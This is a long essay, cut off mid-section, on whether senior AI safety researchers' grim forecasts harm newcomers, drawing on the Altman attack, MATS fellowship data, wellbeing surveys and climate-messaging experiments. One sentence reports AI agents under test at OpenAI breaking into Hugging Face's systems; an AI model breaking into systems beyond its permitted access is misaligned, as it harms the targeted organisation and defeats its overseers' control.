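The best-known attack on someone in the AI industry came from outside the research field. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder. The Justice Department said he was carrying a document with a section about "our impending extinction", Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*. Mills (2026),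 in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, describes him as a community-college student with a part-time job, and nothing in these reports suggests that he was a researcher. He had been active on PauseAI's online forum two years earlier, but FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* says it is unclear what led him to violence. In *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*, Shapira's guest Steven Balik accused Yudkowsky of "calling for bombing" because of a 2023 essay that proposed airstrikes as a way for governments to enforce a ban on dangerous AI. Shapira answered that members of the forum had clearly rejected the accused man's hints about taking matters into his own hands. None of these reports shows that a researcher's statement prompted the attack. The case was still at an early stage in July, when a judge set a date for a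 preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Two days after the attack, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and Thubron, in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, reports no motive connected with AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun, interviewed by the podcast host Qureshi, attributed the wider backlash against AI, including its violence, more to distrust of corporate power than to technical concerns.

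The lack of cases among researchers is only partly reassuring. Even if 1,000 newcomers came to believe in near-certain doom and none attempted a desperate scheme, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a thousand, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and a single attempt could kill people. The attack on Altman's home also suggests that researchers may be the wrong group to count. Someone on the edge of the movement can pick up the prediction of extinction from a headline or a chat server without reading Yudkowsky's arguments against desperate schemes, and has no supervisor who might notice a problem.

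## Public warnings since 2025, and what is known about newcomers' distress and departures

In April 2022, someone who knew that a leading AI safety researcher considered humanity doomed had most likely read it on LessWrong. By 2026, they could have learned it from a book for the general public, a newspaper or an AI company employee who had just resigned. More people may be hurt because the warnings reach a larger audience, but with more sources it is also harder to attribute one newcomer's distress to one speaker.

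### From LessWrong to the general public

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the book argues that future AI systems trained with methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The book's title leaves out the condition about training methods.

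Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, complained that the book relies on parables and makes no predictions that anyone could test on existing AI systems. They also argued that companies make AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and planes. One reader replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance. If the critics are right about the lack of testable predictions, the book is hard on an anxious newcomer regardless of its tone, because she can't look forward to an experiment that might prove it wrong.

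A few months before the book came out, Soares urged people who worry about AI, including those who work in policy, to say so plainly and often in his essay on courage. He thought listeners treat extinction as an embarrassing subject if the speaker sounds embarrassed, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and sensible concern. His advice applies as much to someone with a P(doom) of 20% as to Soares, so if everybody followed it, newcomers would hear more moderate estimates as well as more extreme ones.

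Some of the people now giving warnings have no connection to MIRI, including Hinton, whose estimate is roughly 10%, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The following January he published a long essay about AI's dangers, but in it he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. A student who hears all of them will learn that the danger is widely acknowledged and that near-certain doom is not the usual estimate.

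News events also make people gloomy. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One LessWrong author wrote that some people in AI safety had since started saying "we are in the endgame", though the author thought this was still rare. Newcomers who felt worse that month may have been reacting to the break-in itself.

### LeCun and Chollet on helplessness

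Two prominent AI researchers outside the safety field, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and François Chollet, then at Google, had complained about the effect of such warnings in 2023. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that LeCun did not object to fear that focuses people on finding solutions. But he thought prophecies of doom left most people feeling powerless, and that pessimists "just get depressed and give up". Chollet sometimes heard from people so sure AI would kill them within 10 or 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement.

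They were responding to messages from PauseAI's chat server that a Twitter user called Angantýr had shared. One person described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping, eating and concentrating. Angantýr chose these messages to show what a "malicious ideology" does to its victims, but acknowledged that not everyone in the group was affected in the same way. The messages show that some people were suffering, but not how many.

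LeCun also complained that a small number of well-funded radicals had a lot of influence over policymakers. Those people had clearly not given up. Readers of the April 2022 post had divided in much the same way, with some despairing and others getting to work. Chollet had also met people who weren't saving because they expected AI to bring "an Eden of abundance and bliss". Optimists who are confident that AI will soon change everything can therefore do the same damage to someone's retirement savings as pessimists can.

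Spencer Greenberg, who runs the psychological tools website Clearer Thinking, in effect replied to LeCun in an interview summarized by Rodriguez (2026). He said that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone less than certain still has something to work for. He recommended acceptance, meaning that people should stop mentally resisting the facts and act. His example was a patient with a probably terminal illness who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them. Some people who worked on catastrophic risks had told him that starting a concrete task made them less anxious.

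This is a good answer for people who can find something to do. But LeCun was talking about people who feel powerless, and many who want to work on AI safety can't get into the field.

### How many people apply, and how many get in

The best recruitment figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs beginners in AI safety with experienced mentors for about three months. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives the number of completed applications for the last five cohorts that had started by summer 2026.

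| Cohort | Season | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| 7 | Winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| 8 | Summer 2025 | 1,454 |
| 9 | Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| 10 | Summer 2026 | 2,210 |

Fewer people apply for the winter programmes, so it is fairer to compare each season with the same season a year earlier. Summer applications rose by 23% in 2025 and by 52% in 2026, and winter applications rose by 48%. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants said they had applied to an earlier cohort, which leaves about 1,640 new applicants.

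If grim warnings were deterring most potential recruits, applications probably would not have grown this fast while the warnings were spreading. But the warnings may still have deterred some applicants. Applications could have grown anyway because AI was constantly in the news, and MATS was well known by then and paid fellows a generous stipend. We can't tell from the totals whether calmer public discussion would have led 2,700 people to apply in 2026, or only 1,500.

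MATS (2026) made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. About 95% of applicants received no initial offer, and some of them will have given up on AI safety regardless of what they had read about its prospects.

### How many stay

People on the forums often say that about 80% of MATS alumni stay in AI safety. The figure comes from the programme's own advertisements. In its call for applications to the ninth cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of its alumni were doing such work, without limiting the figure to earlier graduates. MATS didn't explain in those passages how it counted.

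In an earlier survey, conducted in early to mid 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. Seventy-two replied (46%). Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (ways of keeping an AI system safe even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

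A response rate of 46% implies that there were about 157 alumni, so about 85 of them didn't reply. The share of all alumni who stayed in the field could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if all 85 had left, to 90%, if none had. The true figure is probably much nearer the top of that range, since people who don't answer surveys are often just busy. MATS said at the time that it was looking up where each former fellow worked, usually from public information, which may be how it got 80%.

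A later survey, answered by 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025, is less useful. MATS (2026) warns that successful and engaged people were more likely to respond, and recommends treating the survey as an upper bound. It also reports the results inconsistently. Its text gives the share of respondents working at AI safety organizations as between 50% and somewhat over 80% in each cohort, but the accompanying table implies about 95% overall, or 101 of the 106 people it covers.

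The 2024 survey is still informative about the effect of "Death With Dignity", because its respondents were either already in the field when Yudkowsky published the post or joined within about a year. Most of those who replied were still working on alignment one to two years later, so pessimism evidently didn't make it impossible to retain people. But MATS had picked these fellows from a larger group that had already decided to apply, and someone like the MIT student who gave up on alignment after reading the post would never have appeared in its records.

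The jobs people found were often insecure. Of the 2024 respondents, 54% had applied for a job since the programme and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Some fellows stay on for an extension after the main programme, and forum commenters have quoted a 17% unemployment rate for one such group five months later. MATS's retrospective shows that it interviewed or surveyed only 18 people at that point, so 17% means three people.

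### What surveys show about distress

Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking ran the most relevant wellbeing survey. He presented the results in an interview recorded in June 2026 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but the typical respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxious or worried. The difficulties had made 52% at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

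These figures come from a survey open to people working on any high-impact problem, though they are often quoted as if they described AI safety. Clearer Thinking's invitation mentioned climate change, animal welfare and global health as well as AI. Clearer Thinking also invited people who had stopped doing such work. Anyone who saw the link could answer anonymously, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

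People who are struggling are probably more likely than others to answer an open invitation on this subject. Suppose 1,000 people see it, of whom 200 have considered leaving. If 15% of those 200 respond, and 5% of the other 800, the organizers receive 30 replies from people who have considered leaving and 40 from people who haven't. They would report that 43% had considered leaving, when the true rate is 20%.

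One would expect grim forecasts to cause hopelessness more than any other symptom. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people in AI safety also write, 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression and 22% a fear of death. Both were much less common than difficulty switching off or feeling like an impostor, which are familiar complaints in any ambitious profession. This is some evidence, though not decisive, that pessimism isn't the main cause of the distress. Therapists who treat people working on existential risk told 80,000 Hours interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that their patients live in a constant low-level state of emergency, compulsively checking the news and feeling unable to stop working. Someone in that state might tick "difficulty switching off" because the fear that everyone will die keeps her awake.

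The same summary estimates that poor mental health reduces AI safety's total output by 6–7%. Its author got that figure by asking a language model and skimming the answer, so it deserves no weight.

A smaller survey covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing such a career. The organizer, who had no training in social science, had first interviewed 35 people for about an hour each and grouped their answers into 15 barriers and two common kinds of distress. Survey respondents then rated each barrier from 0 to 5. The lack of well-paid local jobs scored highest, at 3.1, and the lack of mentors was next, at 3.0.

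Senior researchers' pessimism wasn't among the 17 items. If it were a major obstacle for these people, it would probably have come up in 35 hours of conversation. But the organizer was asking about careers, and people whom pessimism had already driven away were unlikely to be interviewed.

### Scarce jobs, short grants and isolation

People who write about mental health in AI safety mention many causes besides pessimism. One commenter on the Clearer Thinking results compared them with surveys of early-career academics. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health problems, while 45% in Greenberg's survey had considered cutting back or leaving. The commenter suspected that people in AI safety like to attribute their distress to the exceptional importance of their work, when much of the distress may come from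 long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers.

Another participant replied that academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded. On this view, AI safety ought to produce less distress than academia, so the similar figures suggest that working on catastrophe causes additional distress. The first commenter answered that much of the field consists of fellowships lasting a few months, after which people have to apply for the next grant or programme. In a dataset of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 11% went on to do another. The distress figures can't settle the disagreement, because the surveys asked different questions of people selected in different ways.

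Fellows have described the insecurity themselves. In MATS's 2024 survey of alumni, one respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful. A second called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". A third said the programme had left them feeling they had no place in the field. None of the complaints in the survey report mentions a senior researcher's forecast.

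Senior people can also discourage beginners without saying anything about doom. In his first month in the field, Ryan Kidd, now co-director of MATS, was told that he would have to work out "what tier of god-tier" he was. Kidd took this to mean that a doctorate in physics didn't qualify him. He thinks the shortage of founders and funders has produced "a highly elite set of programs and job market".

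People who find work can still feel isolated. A coach who works with people in AI safety wrote that many of her clients can't discuss their worries with friends or therapists, because explaining the background takes up the whole conversation or the listener immediately offers reassurance. Another author mentioned confidentiality agreements, which may prevent employees from telling an outside therapist what is troubling them. A reader asked whether any company forbids this, so it may be a smaller problem than the others.

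A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has published six case descriptions, altered to hide the patients' identities. One is of an undergraduate who works on AI safety constantly until he burns out. Another is of a graduate who takes a job elsewhere after every organization rejects him. A third is of a woman who is anxious because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and who becomes more anxious when her therapist treats the fear as irrational. The case closest to the alleged harm is that of a researcher who constantly checks what AI safety figures are posting on Twitter, but he is also lonely, lives far from other people in the field, and has relatives who don't share his concern.

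No study seems to isolate the effect of senior researchers' pessimism on newcomers' moods or careers. The surveys show that distress is fairly common among respondents, and the testimony from 2022 shows that grim posts upset some people badly. How much of the distress comes from those posts is unknown. There is better evidence that a lack of jobs and mentors causes distress, if only because people bring it up unprompted.

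### Pensions, doctorates and resignations

Some people have changed their plans because they expect AI to transform or destroy the world. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) takes its title from a remark of this kind. In the comments on another copy of the piece, one person said they regretted every payment they had made into their pension because of developments in the previous week. Asked whether they meant Gemini 1.5, a model Google had just announced, they said that was the main one. A demonstration of what AI could do, rather than a senior researcher's pessimism, had changed this person's mind.

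Deciding to stop saving for retirement requires a very confident forecast. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before a worker retires, and a 10% chance that it makes everyone rich, her pension still matters in the other 80% of cases. The two outcomes would need a combined probability of 90% for her pension to matter in only 10% of cases. Someone with a P(doom) of 25% who stops saving has probably made a mistake, unless she needs the money now or is almost sure that a good outcome would make savings pointless.

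The same kind of reasoning affects careers. One of the psychotherapist's patients was an engineer at a company trying to slow ageing. He believed AI would either destroy humanity or cure ageing by itself, and that either outcome would make his job meaningless, so he quit. He also wondered whether there was any point in exercising or flossing.

Other people interrupt their education to join the field. One former fellow told MATS in 2024 that they would pause their doctorate to work on Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which was a gain for AI safety. They expected the research to be useful for safety and wanted experience with the most advanced models. They also hoped to build up their savings, which suggests that they expected to have a future.

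Jacob Coxon responded differently to the same fear by resigning from Anthropic. His stated reasons included the conduct of the AI companies, which is different from leaving because the cause seems hopeless. Whether his departure was a loss to AI safety depends on what he did next.

In the LessWrong discussion of the pension essay, one writer doubted their own alarm, fearing that worry about AI might be "a form of group mental illness", strengthened by a community of people prone to it. But the writer also found that the ideas made more sense in calm moments. An account like this can't show whether the community had misled the writer or informed them.

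### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could learn a lot from an experiment with students who have signed up for an introductory course on AI safety but haven't yet read much about the subject. Experienced applicants would be less suitable, because many have already read Yudkowsky, so one more grim article might make little difference.

All the students would read the same technical arguments, but half would also learn that a named senior researcher puts P(doom) at 95%, along with his reasons. Half of each group would get a version written in plain, respectful language, and the other half would get one in the hopeless, scornful tone of the harshest posts, making four groups in all. The researchers could measure the effect of learning the estimate by comparing everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't, and the effect of tone by comparing the two versions. Students who hadn't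 seen the estimate would receive it when the study ended.

Before the students read anything, the researchers would record their mood, any history of depression, their income and their own P(doom). They would measure mood again after a week, six months and a year. The long follow-up matters because the first reaction can be misleading. Rodriguez told the audience of 80,000 Hours that she had felt a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, and the therapists she consulted said this was common and that the strain set in later.

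The researchers would also need to measure what the students did. To test directly for self-censorship, they could invite each student to submit a research idea for comment and count how many did. To test for deference, they could see whose P(doom) moved towards 95% and ask those students to explain the argument for it. At the end of the year they would check who had applied for jobs or fellowships in AI safety, using public profiles for anyone who had stopped replying. Desperate gambles are too rare for a study of this size to detect.

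Suppose that 20% of students normally lose interest within a year, and that the grim estimate raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the researchers would need about 1,090 students who saw the estimate and 1,090 who didn't. That is roughly as many people as applied to MATS in summer 2026. Detecting a rise to 30% would take only about 290 students in each group. Testing whether a harsh tone does more damage when it comes with a high estimate would take about four times as many people as testing either effect alone.

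The experiment might upset the students who take part. The grim material is already public, and many of them would come across it anyway, but the researchers would still have to warn them in advance, exclude anyone in a crisis and let people stop at any time.

Researchers would need other methods to measure the rival causes, because nobody should reject applicants at random. MATS already creates a useful comparison, since in summer 2026 it scored applicants and let the top 600 or so proceed to the final stage. Those just above the line were probably very similar to those just below it, so a difference in their moods a few months later would mostly reflect the extra chance of a place. If researchers followed 50 people on each side of the line in each of three rounds, they would have 150 in each group, enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. MATS now runs three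 cohorts a year, so this would take about a year. Funders could test the effect of short grants by using a lottery to give equally qualified researchers either six or twelve months' funding.

An article is also a weak substitute for weekly contact with a supervisor who has despaired. To study that, MATS could ask mentors for their P(doom) before a cohort begins, then compare fellows who ranked the same mentors equally highly but ended up with different ones. Because each cohort has only about 120 fellows, MATS would have to combine several, and mentors would have to answer honestly.

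## What experiments on pessimistic climate messages found

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about pessimism, and psychologists have tested some of the claims in experiments. "Doomism" is the belief that it is too late to prevent catastrophic warming. The climate scientist Michael Mann, its best-known critic, said in a 2024 talk that doomism isn't justified by the science and "potentially leads us down a path of inaction", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024).

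The first half of Mann's charge is about the climate itself. Mann and Hotez (2025), in *Action on climate change faces new threat*, complain of viral posts that make unsupported claims about collapsing ice sheets and imminent extinction. Climate models show that emissions still largely determine how much the planet warms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Earth needs climate action, not climate 'doomism,' scientists say* puts possible warming at 1.4°C to 4.4°C above pre-industrial levels. People who dispute that AI doom is nearly certain can't cite a comparable body of models, so this half of the charge doesn't apply to AI.

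The second half, that doomism makes people stop acting, is a claim about psychology. According to Penn Today's *Why some climate experts are optimistic about the future of cleantech*, Mann has said that depression about the climate has sidelined some former advocates. Stuart (2025), in *I have no future*, also claims that doomism makes people stop acting, and adds that it harms mental health.

Others defend voicing despair. Jem Bendell, who expects societies to collapse and is not a climate scientist, argues in *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2* that scientists avoid despair because of cultural attitudes about emotion and optimism. Kate Marvel, a climate scientist, wrote in a 2018 essay that people facing climate change need courage more than hope. She defined courage as the resolve to do well without the assurance of a happy ending, which is close to what Yudkowsky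 later called dignity.

### The 63-country tournament

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest relevant experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 11 climate messages or to a passage from *Great Expectations*, about 5,000 people per group. One message, meant to cause negative emotions, combined alarming pictures with a text about how quickly the climate was changing. The text claimed that readers who feared mainly for polar bears and coastlines were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

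Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies. They also decided whether to share on social media a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted, picking out certain numbers from a page of 60. One tree was planted for each page they completed, up to eight.

The frightening message raised willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group (94% credible region 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other message. It had little effect on belief in climate change. A different message raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The frightening message also reduced the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who began with low to moderate belief in climate change.

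Vlasceanu and colleagues concluded that both camps in the climate dispute were partly right. They suggested that people who had just read about an overwhelming problem might have seen planting a few trees as futile. But three other messages also appeared to reduce tree planting, and two of these were not gloomy. One asked people to write to a future adult about what they had done for the planet, and the other invited them to work together on cutting emissions. The messages that reduced planting were the ones that took longest to complete, so many people may have lost patience before the tree-planting task at the end.

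A follow-up experiment made both choices take the same time. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025), Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues gave a further task to 3,055 people from six of the countries, who had already read one of the same messages. In each round, participants could rest for ten seconds and earn a small donation, or spend the ten seconds clicking boxes quickly and earn a larger one. The money went to a climate charity in half the rounds and a food charity in the other half.

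People in the control group worked harder for the food charity than for the climate. Those who had read the frightening message showed no such preference. Relative to the food charity, they chose to work for the climate about 3% more often than the control group did. This suggests that fear doesn't generally make people unwilling to make an effort.

The result is fragile, though. Cutler and colleagues tested 11 messages separately at the usual 5% threshold, so they could expect about one false positive in every two experiments even if no message worked. The frightening message met this threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.036, but had no clear effect on their more refined measure of motivation. A relative gain for the climate charity can also arise if people do less for the food charity. The analysis excluded nearly half of the 5,866 eligible people who began the task because they misunderstood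 the instructions or missed too many rounds, and this would have removed anyone too demoralized to pay attention.

### Sharing is cheap

The results for sharing and tree planting probably differ because sharing a post takes a second and lets alarmed people express their alarm, while planting a tree takes several minutes of tedious work and people have to think the tree is worth it.

American data show a similar gap between opinions and actions that require sacrifice. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Not all of the strategies were frightening, so the failure to raise donations isn't specific to pessimistic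 messages.

The gap matters for judging the April 2022 post because the responses to it, hundreds of comments and many resolutions to work on alignment, are closer to sharing a message than to planting trees.

### Fear and the belief that action helps

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that dire messages can backfire because they threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, which people protect by denying the problem. In their first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read a news article about global warming that ended with either dire warnings or possible solutions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism about climate change and the ending with solutions reduced it.

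Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that the second experiment had 45 participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences with the opposite meaning. With about 22 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences, of around 0.85 standard deviations or more. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* calls the original studies underpowered and proposes repeating them with 6,860 people. Feinberg and Willer's explanation is plausible, but the two small experiments support it only weakly.

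The idea that a solution changes the effect of a frightening message has better support from health research. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that frightened people ask themselves whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it. People who answer yes to both deal with the danger, while others deal with their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the threat. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers on fear appeals and found that such messages usually worked as intended, and worked better when they included advice on avoiding the threat.

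Most of that research concerned actions such as quitting smoking or getting vaccinated, which protect the person who takes them. There is also less agreement than the average effect suggests. Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2022) note in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation* that 70 years of research have produced no consensus about how threats affect behaviour, partly because journals prefer striking results.

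A hypothetical example shows how a message can increase fear but reduce motivation. Suppose a student's motivation depends on how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be, multiplied by how much she thinks her work reduces its probability. A grim post frightens her by making the catastrophe seem 50% worse, but it also halves the difference she thinks she can make. Her motivation falls to 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of what it was.

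Witte's two questions also distinguish two kinds of discouragement in AI safety. A newcomer who reads that alignment is hopeless may conclude that no research would help. Contempt for the field's work, or a rejected fellowship application, is more likely to convince her that research might help but that she can't do it. Advice about useful projects addresses the first doubt but not her doubt about her own ability.

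Assuring people that action works doesn't always lead them to act. One message in the 63-country tournament described successful movements and the repair of the ozone layer. It increased support for climate policies among people who had some belief in climate change, but it didn't increase tree planting.

### When every ending is bad

The frightening message in the tournament made climate change seem worse than people had thought, but it didn't imply that nothing could be done. A 2025 experiment tested a more fatalistic message. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* describes a game in which players make choices in a future damaged by climate change, and every story ends badly whatever they choose. Playing it reduced both support for climate policies and action against climate change. The researchers suspected that hopelessness was the cause but didn't measure it, and they recommended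 testing a version in which the player can win. Without that test, it's unclear whether the bad endings caused the effect or players just disliked being lectured.

O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, studied whether people find doom headlines manipulative. They showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed that mixed doom headlines with ordinary climate news and unrelated items. Half of the participants had first watched a video about emotional manipulation in headlines. Those who hadn't seen the video rated doom headlines 4.40 out of 7 for manipulativeness and ordinary climate headlines 3.31. Participants who rated doom headlines one point more manipulative scored, on average, 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale of how often they intended to act to reduce their emissions.

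O'Boyle and colleagues took this as a reason to reconsider using doom to mobilize people. But everyone in the experiment saw doom headlines, so the experiment can't show how they affected intentions. Right-leaning participants found all the climate headlines more manipulative, including the ordinary ones, and political differences might explain both the suspicion and the weaker intentions.

The video partly tests whether suspicion itself weakens intentions. It raised the suspicion rating of doom headlines by 0.94 points. If each point lowered intentions by 0.13, people who saw the video should have scored about 0.12 lower. They scored 0.04 higher, with a margin of error of roughly 0.11 either way. So the suspicion it created doesn't seem to have weakened their intentions, although spontaneous distrust of a speaker might work differently.

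An alarming judgment from experts may also have no effect. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared the effects of two messages on 10,527 people. One stated that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and the other added that scientists also agree this is a crisis. The addition made no useful difference. However, "crisis" is milder than "everyone dies", and most participants had presumably heard climate change called a crisis before.

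### Good news can weaken motivation too

Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found in *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016) that news of progress in reducing carbon emissions weakened people's motivation to do more, because it made climate change seem less of a risk. Distress was more closely connected with motivation than hope was. These findings cast doubt on the assumption, sometimes made by critics of doomism, that hopeful messages would do better.

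*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) similarly found that people who gave more weight to good news about the climate than to bad news later did less for the environment. This is a correlation over time, and an earlier part of the same research, which measured everything at once, found no such link. Still, it is a reason to doubt that cheerful senior researchers would necessarily make juniors work harder. Vaniver's worry that reassurance makes AI developers complacent could also apply to safety researchers.

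People also disagree about what motivates them. In *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, some interviewees with symptoms of depression thought fear worked better than hope, because hope suggests that things are already improving. Some without such symptoms wanted more good news, and one asked why anybody would keep trying if nothing got better.

### Scientists and activists

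Climate scientists are a better comparison for AI safety researchers than members of the public who read one message, because they also spend every working day on a catastrophe. In 2024, the Guardian surveyed scientists who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Of the 380 who replied, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming. Several described despair but were still working on the problem. The survey reached few people who had quit, so it can't show how often despair leads people to quit.

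Results for activists are similarly mixed. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* followed young activists and volunteers alongside other young people. Those who took part in action were more distressed about the climate at the start. Over six months, action was associated with greater hope, wellbeing and connection to other people. General psychological distress fell, while distress about the climate rose. A rise in distress about AI therefore needn't mean that a newcomer's mental health is getting worse. However, people who were already recovering may have been more able to campaign, so taking action may not have caused the activists' improvement.

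*I Get Knocked Down but I Get Up Again* (2025) reports an experiment on people who already supported climate action. Some read that a 2023 United Nations conference had succeeded, because its final agreement was the first to recognize the need to move away from fossil fuels. Others read that it had failed, because the agreement contained no commitment to phase them out. Both descriptions were accurate. After the news of failure, people who were motivated by their own values rather than outside pressure (autonomous motivation) kept identifying with the movement and taking part.

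This partly supports the thinking behind "Death With Dignity", since Yudkowsky wanted people to rely on a motive that would survive bad news. It also suggests that a junior researcher who joined mainly to please her friends or a famous mentor may be the first to stop when the mentor despairs. But losing one argument at a conference is much easier to recover from than being told the whole cause is lost. The participants were also online survey workers who supported the movement, and supporting a movement requires much less of a person than a career does.

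The climate campaigner who described training sessions in the LessWrong comments had dealt with more serious despair. The campaigner belonged to Scientist Rebellion, whose members risk arrest to demand climate action. In the group's experience, optimism is "neither necessary nor even beneficial" for the kind of hope that leads people to act.

This claim makes more sense if hope can mean either expecting to win or believing that one's own actions still matter. Hornsey and Fielding found that news of falling emissions can strengthen the first kind of hope while making action seem less necessary. A campaigner can believe her actions matter without expecting to win, and an AI safety researcher with a P(doom) of 95% can believe her work might lower that probability.

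### How far the findings apply to AI safety

None of the large experiments randomly assigned people to learn that failure was nearly certain. The tournament tested the effects of fear, and the conference experiment tested those of a single setback. The game with only bad endings is the closest match, but its players didn't hear a real forecast from someone they trusted. The climate research is therefore much stronger evidence about frightening language than about an honest estimate that failure is 95% likely.

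Repetition might make the effect larger in AI safety than in these experiments, most of which used one short text. A junior researcher may read or hear grim statements every week. If each of 50 posts reduced her motivation by 1%, she would lose about 40% of it. If she got used to them after the first three, she would lose about 3%. Nobody seems to have measured which is more likely.

A respected colleague's pessimism can harm a junior researcher more than an anonymous survey text can, but the colleague can also answer questions and notice when the junior researcher is struggling. An experiment with strangers doesn't capture either effect.

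One person can make a much larger difference in AI safety research than by planting trees. Each tree in the tournament will absorb about 30 kg of carbon dioxide a year once fully grown, less than a trillionth of what humanity emits. Even a hopeful participant could reasonably think that eight trees wouldn't matter. AI safety is a small field, and a good researcher can account for a noticeable part of its progress. If people give up because their contribution looks negligible, such a researcher has less reason to do so than the participants did.

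However, climate change can be more or less severe. Someone who believes the world will miss its 1.5°C target can still work to limit warming to 2°C instead of 2.5°C, and will probably live to see some benefit. A researcher who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone can reduce the probability from 99% to 98%, but she still expects to die, and even if humanity survives she may never know whether her work made the difference. Mann can tell a despairing campaigner that every tenth of a degree counts, and a senior AI researcher can say the same about every percentage point, but a slightly lower chance of extinction is probably less comforting.

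## Proposals for sharing grim views responsibly

Most proposals for sharing a high P(doom) responsibly come from forum comments, and nobody seems to have tested them on AI safety researchers. Medicine has better evidence, because doctors regularly tell patients that an illness will probably kill them, and researchers have followed those patients afterwards. These conversations are also closer to a student's talk with a supervisor than the short texts in the climate experiments were, because the patient knows the doctor and can ask questions.

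### How doctors break bad news

The best-known method for breaking bad news is the six-step protocol for cancer doctors that Baile, Buckman and colleagues set out in *SPIKES* (2000). UBC's teaching summary, *SPIKES protocol for breaking bad news* (2012), lists four aims: to gather information from the patient, pass on the medical facts, support the patient, and plan the next steps together.

The doctor starts with the setting (S). He finds a private room, makes sure nobody will interrupt, and rehearses what he will say and how he will respond if the patient is upset. Then he asks about her perception (P), or what she already understands about her illness. Next he seeks an invitation (I) by asking how much she wants to know. If she doesn't want details, he offers to answer questions later or to talk to a relative.

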